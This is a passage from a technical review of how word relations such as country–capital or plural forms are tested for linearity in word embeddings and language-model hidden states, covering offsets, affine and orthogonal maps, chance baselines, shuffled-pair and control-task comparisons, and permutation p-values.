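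Their more successful method, LRCos, looks for words that are close to the subject and that a logistic regression recognises as objects of the relation, so it is not a map from subjects to objects. With word2vec vectors, its accuracy on inflection was 87.2 per cent, compared with 61.0 per cent for a single offset. For people and their occupations, in vectors that Drozd and colleagues built from co-occurrence counts, LRCos reached 52 per cent and the single offset 10.6 per cent. The single offset mostly returned similar people instead of occupations. In those vectors, for example, the nearest neighbours of Bach are Haydn and Schubert.

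The errors of LRCos show how little it relies on information about individual pairs. For the third-person form of "happen", it returned "realizes", which has the right ending but is the wrong verb. Accuracy on lexicographic relations was at most 18 per cent. For synonyms in particular, the objects do not form a class that a classifier could recognise.

*Relation Induction in Word Embeddings Revisited* (Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert, 2018) tests whether a new pair of words belongs to a relation. Scoring pairs by the relation's average offset can rank a wrong pair above a right one. For the capital relation, "horse" and "horses" scored 0.84 while "Madrid" and "Spain" scored 0.73, because the embeddings of a word and its plural are so close that the score stays high whatever offset is added. The paper therefore introduces two models that also estimate whether each word is of the right type.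 One treats the offsets as varying around an average. The other fits a map from subject to object using Bayesian linear regression, which predicts each coordinate of the object's embedding from the subject's embedding and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

Because there were few pairs, they first compressed the subject vectors to about half as many dimensions as there were training pairs, so 45 pairs would leave 22 dimensions. They tested most relations by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the pairs into ten parts and testing on each part after fitting on the other nine. The scores below are for word2vec vectors trained on news. They are mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one. DiffVec is another collection of word pairs, with far more examples of some relations than BATS.

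| Relation | Pairs | Offset model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader terms (DiffVec) | 1,173 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Parts and wholes (DiffVec) | 2,825 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Animals and sounds (BATS) | 50 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Countries and languages (BATS) | 50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Countries and capitals (BATS) | 50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Regular plurals (BATS) | 50 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Exact synonyms (BATS) | 50 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
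| Broader terms for animals (BATS) | 50 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The offset model scored 0.77 on average over the 40 relations of BATS, and regression scored 0.64. Regression's performance depends heavily on the amount of data. In the two rows on broader terms, it did very well with over a thousand pairs and very badly with fifty, although the two collections also differ in other respects. Bouraoui and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by reducing the training set for parts and wholes step by step. The offset model overtook regression once less than an eighth of the pairs (roughly 320) remained. So a poor regression score on a relation with few training pairs doesn't show that the relation is non-linear.

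Good scores may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize the right types of words. For each correct pair, Bouraoui and colleagues generated about five wrong ones. One was the pair reversed, one came from another relation and one was random, and a model can often reject these three because the words are of the wrong type. Only the other two, which combined the subject with another pair's object, required the model to know which object belongs to which subject.

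### Ethayarajh's orthogonal maps

Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, tested whether a relation could be an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or a reflection (a matrix R with RᵀR = I). Most relations in the Google set have fewer than 250 pairs, so Ethayarajh did not fit R to the pairs themselves.

1. Compute the average offset b of the relation's pairs.
2. Take the GloVe vectors of 2,000 random words as the columns of a matrix X, and add b to each column to get a second matrix Y.
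3. Find the orthogonal matrix R for which RX is closest to Y, and, for comparison, the least-squares matrix A with no such restriction.

Averaged over the 14 relations of the Google set, the orthogonal maps found the right object for 76.1 per cent of subjects, the constant offsets for 78.2 per cent and the unrestricted matrices for 79.8 per cent. The offsets had the highest average cosine with the right object (0.768), followed by the unrestricted matrices (0.749) and the orthogonal maps (0.743). The gap was large for some relations, such as from cities to their states, where the offset was right 92.6 per cent of the time and the orthogonal map 52.9 per cent.

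Ethayarajh concluded that orthogonal and linear maps can represent word relations as well as offsets do. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because both kinds of matrix were fitted to imitate an offset. For the unrestricted matrix one can work out exactly what it does. Its formula is A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and since every column of Y is a column of X plus b, this reduces to

A = I + b mᵀ

where m is the vector for which m·x is, on average over the 2,000 words, as close to 1 as possible. So A moves each word x to x + (m·x) b. Every word still moves along the same direction b, and only the length of the step varies. The small gain in accuracy therefore can't come from any richer pattern than an offset of variable length. Ethayarajh also computed b from the same pairs that served as the test, so the percentages describe how well the maps fit known pairs and not how well they predict new ones.

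### One word as a mixture of others

The equation king − man + woman ≈ queen writes one word's vector as a weighted sum of three others, with the weights fixed at 1, −1 and 1. Regression can choose the weights instead:

queen ≈ α·king + β·man + γ·woman

The variance explained is then one minus the ratio of the squared length of what is left over to the squared length of queen. It is always at least as high as with the fixed weights, so a good fit is not enough to establish the relation. Weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.5, for example, might fit well, but they would show that queen resembles both king and woman, with no role for the step from man to woman. The best weights for the next pair could also be quite different. Even unrelated words explain part of a vector, and adding more of them explains more of it.

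Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, use a version that avoids some of this. They treat a word2vec vector as the sum of vectors for the word's root and its other parts, such as an ending, and fit the vectors of all the parts jointly by least squares. Because many words share an ending, they can leave a word out, add up the vectors of its parts and compare the sum with the word's actual vector. They repeat the test 100 times with words and parts paired at random, and accept the result only if the true pairing does better every time. For a suffix, this is close to testing a constant offset, since the suffix has the same vector in every word.

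Weighted sums of embeddings can also help move a vocabulary from one language model to another. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Neto, 2025) takes a token that only the first model has and approximates its vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of a few tokens that both models have. The algorithm picks the shared token whose vector best matches the remainder, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has k tokens. It then sums the second model's vectors for those tokens, using the same weights, to get the new token's vector in that model.

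With k = 64, this method gave Mistral NeMo the vocabulary of Llama 3 and lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, modestly from 64.5 to 62.2 per cent. Setting all the new vectors to zero gave 58.5 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55.9 to 14.6 per cent, probably because the two models divide numbers into tokens differently. In a second experiment, in which a small Llama model received the vocabulary of Qwen, zero vectors did as well on MMLU as the weighted sums, so that score was not evidence that the sums were accurate. In both experiments, each set of weights describes a single token, so the weights don't test whether a rule holds for many pairs.

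### The same word in two models

A map between models uses the same formulas as a map across word pairs. Each pair now consists of the vectors for the same word, such as "Paris", in two models, so no relation between different words is involved. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted least-squares maps between all ordered pairs of five models. Each map had up to 2,048 × 2,048 adjustable numbers, about 4.2 million, and only 128 training examples. On held-out examples, the nearest of 32 candidates was the right one 70 to 97 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent by chance. A map with far more adjustable numbers than training examples can therefore still predict new cases, provided the regularity is strong.

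Such a result implies that if a relation is linear in one model, it is also linear in the other. If an invertible matrix M maps every vector in the first model to its counterpart in the second, and W maps subjects to objects in the first, then MWM⁻¹ maps subjects to objects in the second. The result can't show that countries and capitals are linearly related in either model, because two models can match in this way even if no relation is linear in either.

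### Strict maps and free maps

An affine map can fit more relations than a constant offset, but it can also fit accidental patterns in a small set of pairs, so its success is weaker evidence. An orthogonal matrix is between the two in flexibility, with 44,850 adjustable numbers for vectors of 300 entries.

Testing on held-out pairs removes much of the affine map's advantage, and with few pairs its extra parameters can make its predictions worse, as Bouraoui and colleagues' results for synonyms show. Even in a fair test, success with a constant offset means something different from success with an affine map. If a constant offset predicts the held-out capitals, then countries and capitals form parallel arrangements, and one country with its capital is enough to find the rest. If only an affine map predicts them, then a matrix can extract information about a capital from its country's vector,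 but the two sets of words may be arranged quite differently.

Fitting both a strict map, such as a rotation, and a freer one, such as a ridge map, to the same data shows how much the extra freedom contributes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) did this for maps between language models, using vectors that make a model more likely to produce a given word. In late layers, a rotation picked out the intended word at least as often as a ridge map in 49 of 56 pairs of models. Here the extra freedom added almost nothing, which supports the stronger claim that the models' vectors differ by little more than a rotation.

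Kielian and colleagues got the opposite result with input vectors. They replaced Gemma's vectors for shared tokens with vectors mapped from the model Qwen3-4B and rescaled to the usual length, then tested Gemma on two-choice questions about everyday physical reasoning. The orthogonal and least-squares maps both retrieved about 98 per cent of held-out tokens. Gemma answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly with the least-squares vectors, close to its original 79 per cent, but only 54 per cent with the orthogonal ones, barely better than guessing.

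## What must a linear fit beat before it counts as evidence?

A linear map that predicts held-out capitals with a cosine of 0.7 may have captured which capital belongs to which country. It may instead have captured only what all capitals have in common, and part of its score may be due to chance. To separate these possibilities, researchers use baselines, which repeat the test where the relation is absent to see how much of the score remains. Each baseline rules out only some explanations, so a fit that beats one can still fail against another.

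### How much a regression explains by chance

A linear map between 300-dimensional vectors can fit 50 training pairs exactly, even if the object vectors are random. Each entry of the object vector has its own row of the matrix W, with 300 adjustable numbers, and the 50 pairs impose only 50 equations on that row. These equations always have a solution if the subject vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The same holds for any number of pairs n up to the number of dimensions d.

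When an exact fit is impossible, chance still explains part of the variance. The amount follows from elementary geometry and is not a finding of any study of embeddings. Suppose we regress one vector with d entries on k others, and all of them point in random directions. The regression reproduces the part of the first vector that lies in the k-dimensional space of weighted sums of the others. Choose d perpendicular axes so that the first k lie in this space. The squared coordinates add up to the squared length, and a random direction favours no axis, so each axis accounts for 1/d of the total on average. The expected share explained is therefore

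k/d

When vectors have 300 entries, three random vectors explain on average 1 per cent of another vector, 30 explain 10 per cent, and 300 explain all of it. The standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points for three vectors and 2.4 for 30.

The rule also applies to a linear map fitted across word pairs. Each coordinate of the object is predicted from the d coordinates of the subject, using all n pairs. Subtracting the averages removes one dimension, so random objects give an expected R² of d/(n − 1) on the training pairs when n is larger than d + 1. For the 1,173 pairs of broader terms that Bouraoui and colleagues used, that would be 300/1,172, or 26 per cent. Relations with fewer pairs fit better by chance, which matters when comparing BATS groups of very unequal size, such as those of Nedumpozhimana and colleagues. Testing on held-out pairs removes this advantage, because a map fitted to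 random objects does not help predict new ones.

Choosing the predictors to fit the target raises the chance level further. Among 300,000 random vectors of 300 entries, the one closest to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.26 with it. That vector alone explains about 7 per cent of the target, seven times as much as three vectors chosen in advance explain together. Goddard and Neto's algorithm searches for the best-matching tokens, so a baseline for it would have to include the same search.

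### Why unrelated words explain more than random numbers

The k/d rule assumes that vectors point evenly in all directions, but word vectors do not. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that all the vectors in an embedding share a common component, and that the few directions with the most variation largely reflect word frequency. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports the average cosine between token vectors in several text-embedding models. This average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but it was 0.26 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and 0.81 in instructor-large.

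A simplified model, again not one from the literature, shows how much this matters. Let every word vector have length 1 and consist of a part along one common direction and a remainder perpendicular to all the other remainders. Any two words then have the same cosine a. By symmetry, the best prediction of one word from k others is a multiple of their sum. The sum has squared length k + k(k − 1)a and a dot product of ka with the target, so the share explained is

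ka² / (1 + (k − 1)a)

Three unrelated words would explain 13 per cent of a fourth if a is 0.26, and 76 per cent if a is 0.81. A regression of "queen" on "king", "man" and "woman" that explains 60 per cent could therefore be well above chance in one model and below it in another.

Hidden states can be even more uneven. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine above 0.90 between hidden states of unrelated questions in several Qwen models, so it subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large language models and finds that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as uneven as the next most uneven one. Because models differ this much, a general formula can't replace a measurement in the model being studied.

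To measure the baseline for "queen", one would draw three random words about as frequent as "king", "man" and "woman", fit the regression, and repeat this many times. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier research that found frequent tokens have much shorter embeddings than rare ones. If the random words were mostly rare, the comparison would partly measure frequency. Subtracting the average vector from every word vector helps but leaves the frequency directions in place.

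### Guesses that ignore the subject

Uniform guessing, which picks one of the candidate objects at random, is right 2 per cent of the time when there are 50 capitals. A map that does clearly better has not succeeded by luck alone. Hernandez and colleagues mark random-guessing accuracy separately for each of their 47 relations because the number of possible answers differs greatly.

The majority baseline answers every held-out subject with the most frequent object among the training pairs. If 60 of 100 people are American, 20 British and 20 French, a uniform guess among the three nationalities is right 33 per cent of the time, and always answering "American" is right 60 per cent of the time. A map with 58 per cent accuracy easily beats the uniform guess, but it could have done so just by learning which answer is common. In a one-to-one relation such as country and capital, no training object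 is right for a held-out subject, so the majority baseline scores zero and uniform guessing is the baseline to beat.

For scores that compare vectors, the equivalent of the majority baseline is to predict the average of the training objects for every subject. A map that beats this baseline has learned more than what the objects have in common. R² already includes this comparison, but a study that reports a high average cosine should also report the baseline's cosine.

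### Shuffled pairs

A shuffled-pair baseline reassigns the objects to the subjects at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the fit, the choice of ridge penalty and the test on held-out pairs. Only the pairing changes, while the words, their frequencies and the number of pairs stay the same, so the baseline accounts for chance fits, the common component and the types of words. If a map fitted to pairs such as France and Ottawa scores as well as one fitted to the true pairs, the score is not evidence that the map captures which capital belongs to which country. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this baseline, training the probe on randomly permuted embeddings.

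Fournier and colleagues turned this idea into a measure for constant offsets. They computed the offset concentration, the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. They then shuffled the objects within the relation 50 times, avoiding true pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets. It is 0.5 if the true pairing makes no difference and 1 if the cosines between true offsets are always higher. The table gives their results for word2vec on BATS.

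| Offset concentration for | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Objects shuffled within the relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Objects from another relation in the same group | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Random words as subjects | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random words as objects | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
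| **Pairing consistency of true pairs** | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

For encyclopedic relations, shuffling lowers the concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the agreement between offsets comes from where the two classes of words lie. Objects from a different relation give an even higher concentration, 0.260. But for inflection, shuffling removes more than half of the concentration. When both subjects and objects were random words, the concentration was zero, so every group would have looked like a success if compared with that baseline alone.

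All four consistency scores for true pairs are above 0.5, whereas the artificial sets scored almost exactly 0.5. Fournier and colleagues conclude from this that word vectors encode relations as offsets, though the effect is small for the encyclopedic and lexicographic groups. The baseline also changed the order of the groups. Word2vec solved more analogy questions about encyclopedic relations than about derivational ones (19.8 per cent against 15.8), but its pairing consistency was higher for the derivational relations. On inflectional relations, Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a database of general knowledge, solved only 36 per cent of the questions while word2vec solved 69 per cent, yet Numberbatch had the higher consistency, 0.924.

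Shuffling does not rule out every alternative explanation. "Paris" may be closer to "France" than to other countries, in which case a map that returns the subject's own vector unchanged would beat every shuffle. Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline tests for this. A map could also beat the shuffles by sending European countries to the region of European capitals without distinguishing among them. Shuffling capitals only within each continent would test for that. In many-to-one relations, a shuffle leaves many pairs correct. In the example with three nationalities, 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44 per cent, of the people would keep the right nationality on average, so one needs the majority baseline as well.

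### Random vectors and untrained networks

Replacing the subjects with random vectors while keeping the true objects measures how much of a score comes from the objects alone. Replacing the objects instead measures what the subjects contribute. Embeddings of random words are usually a stricter control than random numbers, which lack the component that real embeddings share.

Random categories provide a similar check on claims about the geometry of concepts. Two papers had reported that in the language model Gemma, after a certain rescaling, the vector for a broad concept such as animal is perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower concept such as mammal, and that categories form the corners of regular shapes. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same geometry with nonsense categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin"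 and "cactus", and with random unembeddings. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are even closer to perpendicular than those in 300, since the standard deviation of their cosine is 1/√d in d dimensions.

The words nearest to a predicted vector can mislead in the same way. In GPT-2 Large, the ten tokens closest to a random direction are usually unrelated. But by one informal estimate, about one random direction in five has many nearby tokens that seem related, such as third-person singular verbs. A meaningful-looking list of neighbours is therefore weak evidence unless the lists for random directions look clearly worse.

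Running the full test on an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the model but random weights, controls for the possibility that the fit comes from the input or the architecture instead of from what the model has learned. Averaging token embeddings, for example, can produce a fit without any learning. If a tokenizer splits "lifeless" into "life" and "less", the average for the whole word is half the vector of "life" plus half the vector of "less". Every word that splits this way then fits the affine relation o = ½s + b exactly, where s is the vector of the stem, o is the average for the whole word, and b is half the vector of "less". This holds even if all the token vectors are random.

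*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show regions responding to photographs of people. The paper trains linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the hidden states of the language model BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random copies. Random layers still preserve much of the information about which words a review contains, and a probe can use it to classify the review.

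The paper also predicts the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states of Pythia-160M. The random copies in this test kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which random layers reduced to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end of the network. The comparison separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain, so a tie would not have meant that the hidden states lacked geographical information.

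### Control tasks

A probe with many parameters may memorise the answer for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main task was to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the same overall frequencies as in the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

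| Vectors | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on ELMo's first layer are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can also learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe has much less capacity to memorise, though it still reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on random labels. Restricting its matrix to rank 10 lowered this to 64.0 per cent and reduced accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points.

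Probes on the second layer are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network (96.6 against 96.3 per cent). But their selectivities differ by 10.8 points, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that probes on the untrained network rely more on word identity. The baselines test different things, so a result that barely beats one can clearly beat the other.

For a relation, the control task would assign each subject a random object and keep that assignment fixed. If every subject has one pair and the test subjects are new, memorising the training pairs doesn't help at test time, so the control serves the same purpose as shuffling. The control is useful when the same subject occurs in training and test, for example if both sets contain hidden states of "Miles Davis" from different sentences.

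*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has one label, so the best model memorises a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective method compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the vectors themselves may help a probe learn random labels, in which case control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing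 and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

### A high cosine that identifies nothing

An invented example shows how much depends on choosing a suitable baseline. Suppose there are 50 capitals, and the vector of each is

o_i = c + u_i

where c is the same for all capitals and u_i belongs to one capital only. All these components have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Every o_i then has length √2. A map that predicts c for every country has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the correct capital. It has exactly the same cosine with the other 49, so it identifies none of them.

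A second map that predicts c + 0.1u_i has a cosine of 0.77 with the correct capital and 0.70 with each of the others, so it ranks the correct capital first every time. Its average cosine with the correct capital is 0.07 higher than that of a map with no information about the pairing.

The constant map looks good or bad depending on the comparison. The figures assume vectors with 300 entries and 40 training pairs.

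| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Does it expose the constant map? |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction as the prediction | cosine near 0 | No |
| Random numbers in place of the objects | cosine near 0 | No |
| Uniform guess | accuracy 2% | Only if one measures accuracy |
| Most frequent training object | accuracy 0% | No |
| Average training object | cosine 0.70 | Yes |
| Shuffled pairs | cosine 0.71 | Yes |
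| Control task with random capitals | cosine 0.71 | Yes |

A comparison with an untrained network would reveal the constant map's failure only if that network's object vectors happened to have an equally large common component. Subtracting the average training object before computing cosines also helps distinguish the two maps. For a held-out country, the constant map's cosine with the correct capital then falls to 0.16, the same as with the other nine held-out capitals. The second map's cosine is 0.66 with the correct capital and at most 0.13 with any other.

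### From repeated shuffles to a p-value

One shuffle may score unusually high or low, so researchers repeat it. Let m be the number of shuffles and b the number that score at least as high as the true pairs. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If the pairing makes no difference, the true score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, and the formula gives the probability of a rank at least as high as the one observed. In the example with the capitals, every shuffle ties with the constant map, so b = m and p = 1. If none of 99 shuffles scores at least as high as the second map, p = 0.01. Guo and colleagues require the true pairing to beat all 100 random ones, which corresponds to p = 1/101.

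Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against using b/m instead, because it can give a p-value of zero. In their example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states the assumptions under which the formula with the added ones is exact.

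The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. With 20 shuffles the minimum is 0.048, which is enough for a single test at the usual 5 per cent level. Testing all 40 BATS relations at that level would yield two false positives on average if none were linear. Dividing the threshold by 40 guards against this, but then each relation needs at least 799 shuffles. A study should also report the gap between the true score and the shuffled ones, because a small p-value is evidence only that the pairing matters, not of how much.

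Each shuffle has to repeat every choice the researchers made to improve the true score. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, choose the layer of the subject's hidden state separately for each relation. The best of 30 layers will score higher than a typical one even when no layer contains the relation, so the baseline should also use the best of 30 layers after each shuffle.

Earlier studies found that the internal vectors of different neural networks, including vision and language models, become more alike as the networks grow. But common similarity scores rise by chance with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both by shuffling the correspondence between examples and repeating the search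 over layers each time. The trend then largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity, though the networks still agreed significantly on which examples are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and applies each shuffle to all layers at once, which preserves the similarities between layers of the same model.

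## Are grammatical relations more linear than factual and lexical ones?

In most tests of constant offsets in word vectors, inflectional relations score highest. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues test a more general kind of linearity and find that, in three models, all the grammatical relations in BATS are perfectly linear and the factual and lexical ones are not. However, random vectors would also score perfectly on nearly one-to-one relations, and a relation like country to language can't score perfectly in any embedding. Tests on new word pairs are better evidence that grammatical relations are more linear.

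### Measuring the error

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues test the implicit equation Ls + Ro = 0. They stack the subject vector s and the object vector o, each with d entries, into one vector [s; o], and place L and R side by side in one d × 2d matrix M. The equation then becomes M[s; o] = 0.

Few relations have an exact solution, so the method minimizes the total squared length of M[s; o] over the related pairs while keeping the squared length at least 1 for every unrelated pair. The error is this minimum divided by the number of related pairs, and it is zero for a perfectly linear relation. Searching all possible matrices would be slow, so the paper simplifies the problem.

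1. A singular value decomposition of the related pairs yields perpendicular directions u_k. For each direction, σ_k² is the sum of the squared components of the related pairs along it.
2. The search considers only matrices whose rows are these directions, each multiplied by √x_k with x_k ≥ 0. Since M has d rows, at most d of the 2d directions receive a weight.
3. The squared length of Mv for any pair v is then Σ x_k (u_k·v)², which is linear in the weights x_k.

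The result is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. It minimises Σ σ_k² x_k, subject to Σ x_k (u_k·v)² ≥ 1 for every unrelated pair v. Because of the second step, the solution may have a higher error than the best possible M.

The data are the extended BATS relations, which have 100 entries each. The unrelated pairs are all other combinations of a relation's subjects and objects. The three models are GloVe and two language models trained to fill in missing words, RoBERTa and the more recent ModernBERT.

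| Group | Unrelated pairs per relation | Error, GloVe | Error, RoBERTa | Error, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 11,765 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational | 13,910 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 7,545 | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Lexicographic | 63,923 | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Each number is an average over the relations in a group. Among the lexicographic relations, parts and wholes had errors of 1.30, 1.11 and 1.17 in the three models, while binary antonyms had errors of about 0.33 in all three. The paper concludes that one-to-one relations are more likely to be linear and that the two language models generally encode relations more linearly than GloVe.

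### Zero error with random vectors

The zeros for grammar follow from elementary linear algebra, though the paper does not make this argument. Suppose a relation has 100 one-to-one pairs and the embeddings have 300 entries. If the 100 subject vectors are linearly independent, a matrix L can send them to any 100 vectors, and the same is true of R and the objects. Let L send the first subject to (1, 0, 0, …), the second to (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and let R send each object to minus L's output for its subject. The two outputs then sum to exactly zero for every related pair. For every unrelated pair, the sum has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its squared length is 2.

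This construction requires only that the word vectors be linearly independent, which random vectors almost always are when there are fewer of them than dimensions. It would therefore also work if the objects were shuffled. The restricted search also finds a solution. The 100 related pairs span at most 100 of the 600 dimensions, and a direction in which they have no component adds nothing to the error, however large its weight. Unrelated pairs do have components in such directions, so large weights there satisfy all the conditions without adding to the error. Similarly, a regression can fit 50 pairs exactly in 300 dimensions because the dimensions outnumber the pairs.

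Like a mother with several children, a subject can have several objects without raising the error, as long as no other subject shares them. This matters for word formation, where the largest derivational relation has 202 related pairs and the largest number of unrelated pairs for any such relation is 20,200. These figures fit 101 subjects with two objects each and no sharing, since 101 subjects × 202 objects gives 20,402 pairs, which equals 202 + 20,200.

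Nedumpozhimana and colleagues gave random vectors to words missing from GloVe's vocabulary, and the grammatical relations still had zero error. This may amount to a small test with random vectors, but the paper does not report how many words were missing.

### Countries that share a language

The errors for the other two groups also say less about the embeddings than they seem to. As the example of India and Ireland showed, the implicit equation can't be exact when two subjects share some objects but not others. The same is true of France, where people speak French, and Canada, where they speak French and English. Whatever the four vectors are,

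[France; English] = [France; French] − [Canada; French] + [Canada; English]

so a matrix M that sends the three pairs on the right to zero also sends (France, English) to zero. No embedding can give this relation zero error, and neither more training nor more dimensions would help.

Kazemi and Poole (2018), in *SimplE Embedding for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, proved a version of this for methods such as TransE and TransH, which compare a mapped subject with a mapped object. Their own method multiplies the subject, relation and object vectors entry by entry and sums the products. They proved that it can represent any set of relations if the vectors are long enough, so the obstacle for methods like TransE is the form of their equation.

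In the French example, no choice of M gives a smaller error than one that sends France to 1/3, Canada to −1/3, French to 0 and English to 2/3. Each output here is a single number.

| Pair | Related | Sum | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, French | yes | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Canada, French | yes | −1/3 | 1/9 |
| Canada, English | yes | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| France, English | no | 1 | 1 |

The average error is 1/9, or 0.11. It can't be lower because the lengths of the three related pairs must add up to at least the length of the unrelated pair.

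In a larger example, suppose that many countries share English and each also has one language of its own. As the number of countries grows, the average error of the best M approaches 0.19. The error has an average squared length of 0.28 for the pairs with English and only 0.11 for the pairs with the countries' own languages. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report that India's pairs with Hindi and Malayalam fit better than its pair with English, and attribute this to India's stronger association with the first two languages. The calculation gives the same order without any information about how strongly the embeddings associate a country with a language.

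### Comparing the three models

If the subject vectors are linearly independent and so are the object vectors, L and R can map the words to any points. The lowest possible error then depends only on which words are related, so it is the same in every embedding. This probably applies to all the encyclopedic relations. Each has about 100 subjects and, judging by its counts of related and unrelated pairs, at most about 120 objects, far below the embedding dimension of 300. If so, any differences between the models on these relations must come from the restriction on M in the second step of the method. The three models' errors are almost equal here, as they are for binary antonyms.

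The restriction can increase the error. When the subject vectors are linearly independent, there is a matrix that sends every subject to the same vector of length 1, ignores the object, and has an error of exactly 1 on any relation. The errors of 1.11 to 1.30 for parts and wholes are therefore higher than that of a solution with no information about parts or wholes.

The lexicographic relations have many more objects, about 650 on average by the same kind of estimate. That is more than GloVe's 300 dimensions but fewer than the 768 or 1,024 of RoBERTa and ModernBERT, depending on the version. GloVe's object vectors can't all be independent, so R has less freedom. We would expect a higher error for GloVe from the number of dimensions alone, so it is weak evidence that newer models encode relations more linearly.

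The paper reports no results on held-out pairs and no control with random vectors. Repeating the calculation with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the error on encyclopedic and lexicographic relations comes from the pattern of shared objects. If random vectors also had an error of about 0.46 on encyclopedic relations, the embeddings would have contributed nothing to that result.

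We already know that random vectors would give zero for grammatical relations, so only held-out pairs can test the equation. One could fit M to 80 subjects and their objects, then check for each of the other 20 subjects whether the correct object gives a shorter M[s; o] than the alternatives. With random vectors, the correct object would come first no more often than by chance. Clear success with real embeddings would show that the equation captures a regularity that extends to new words.

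### Morphology in GPT-J and Llama-7B

Xia and Kalita put the BATS pairs in prompts and used eight examples per relation to estimate a map from the subject's hidden state in an early or middle layer to the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. They computed the map's matrix W from the model's derivatives, a method they adapted from Hernandez and colleagues. They tested each map on pairs outside the eight examples, and kept only pairs for which the model itself produces the right object, which was nearly all of them.

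Their score is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same first token. This avoids the problem with shared languages, because the map only has to reproduce the model's top answer, without rejecting a second language. They compared the affine map Ws + b, in which W is multiplied by an extra scaling factor, to Ws alone.

| Relations | Model | W alone (%) | Affine map (%) |
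|---|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations, English | GPT-J | 90 | 95 |
| Non-morphological relations, English | GPT-J | 40 | 61 |
| Plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | Llama-7B | 56 | 68 |
| Colours of things, in other languages | Llama-7B | 19 | 70 |

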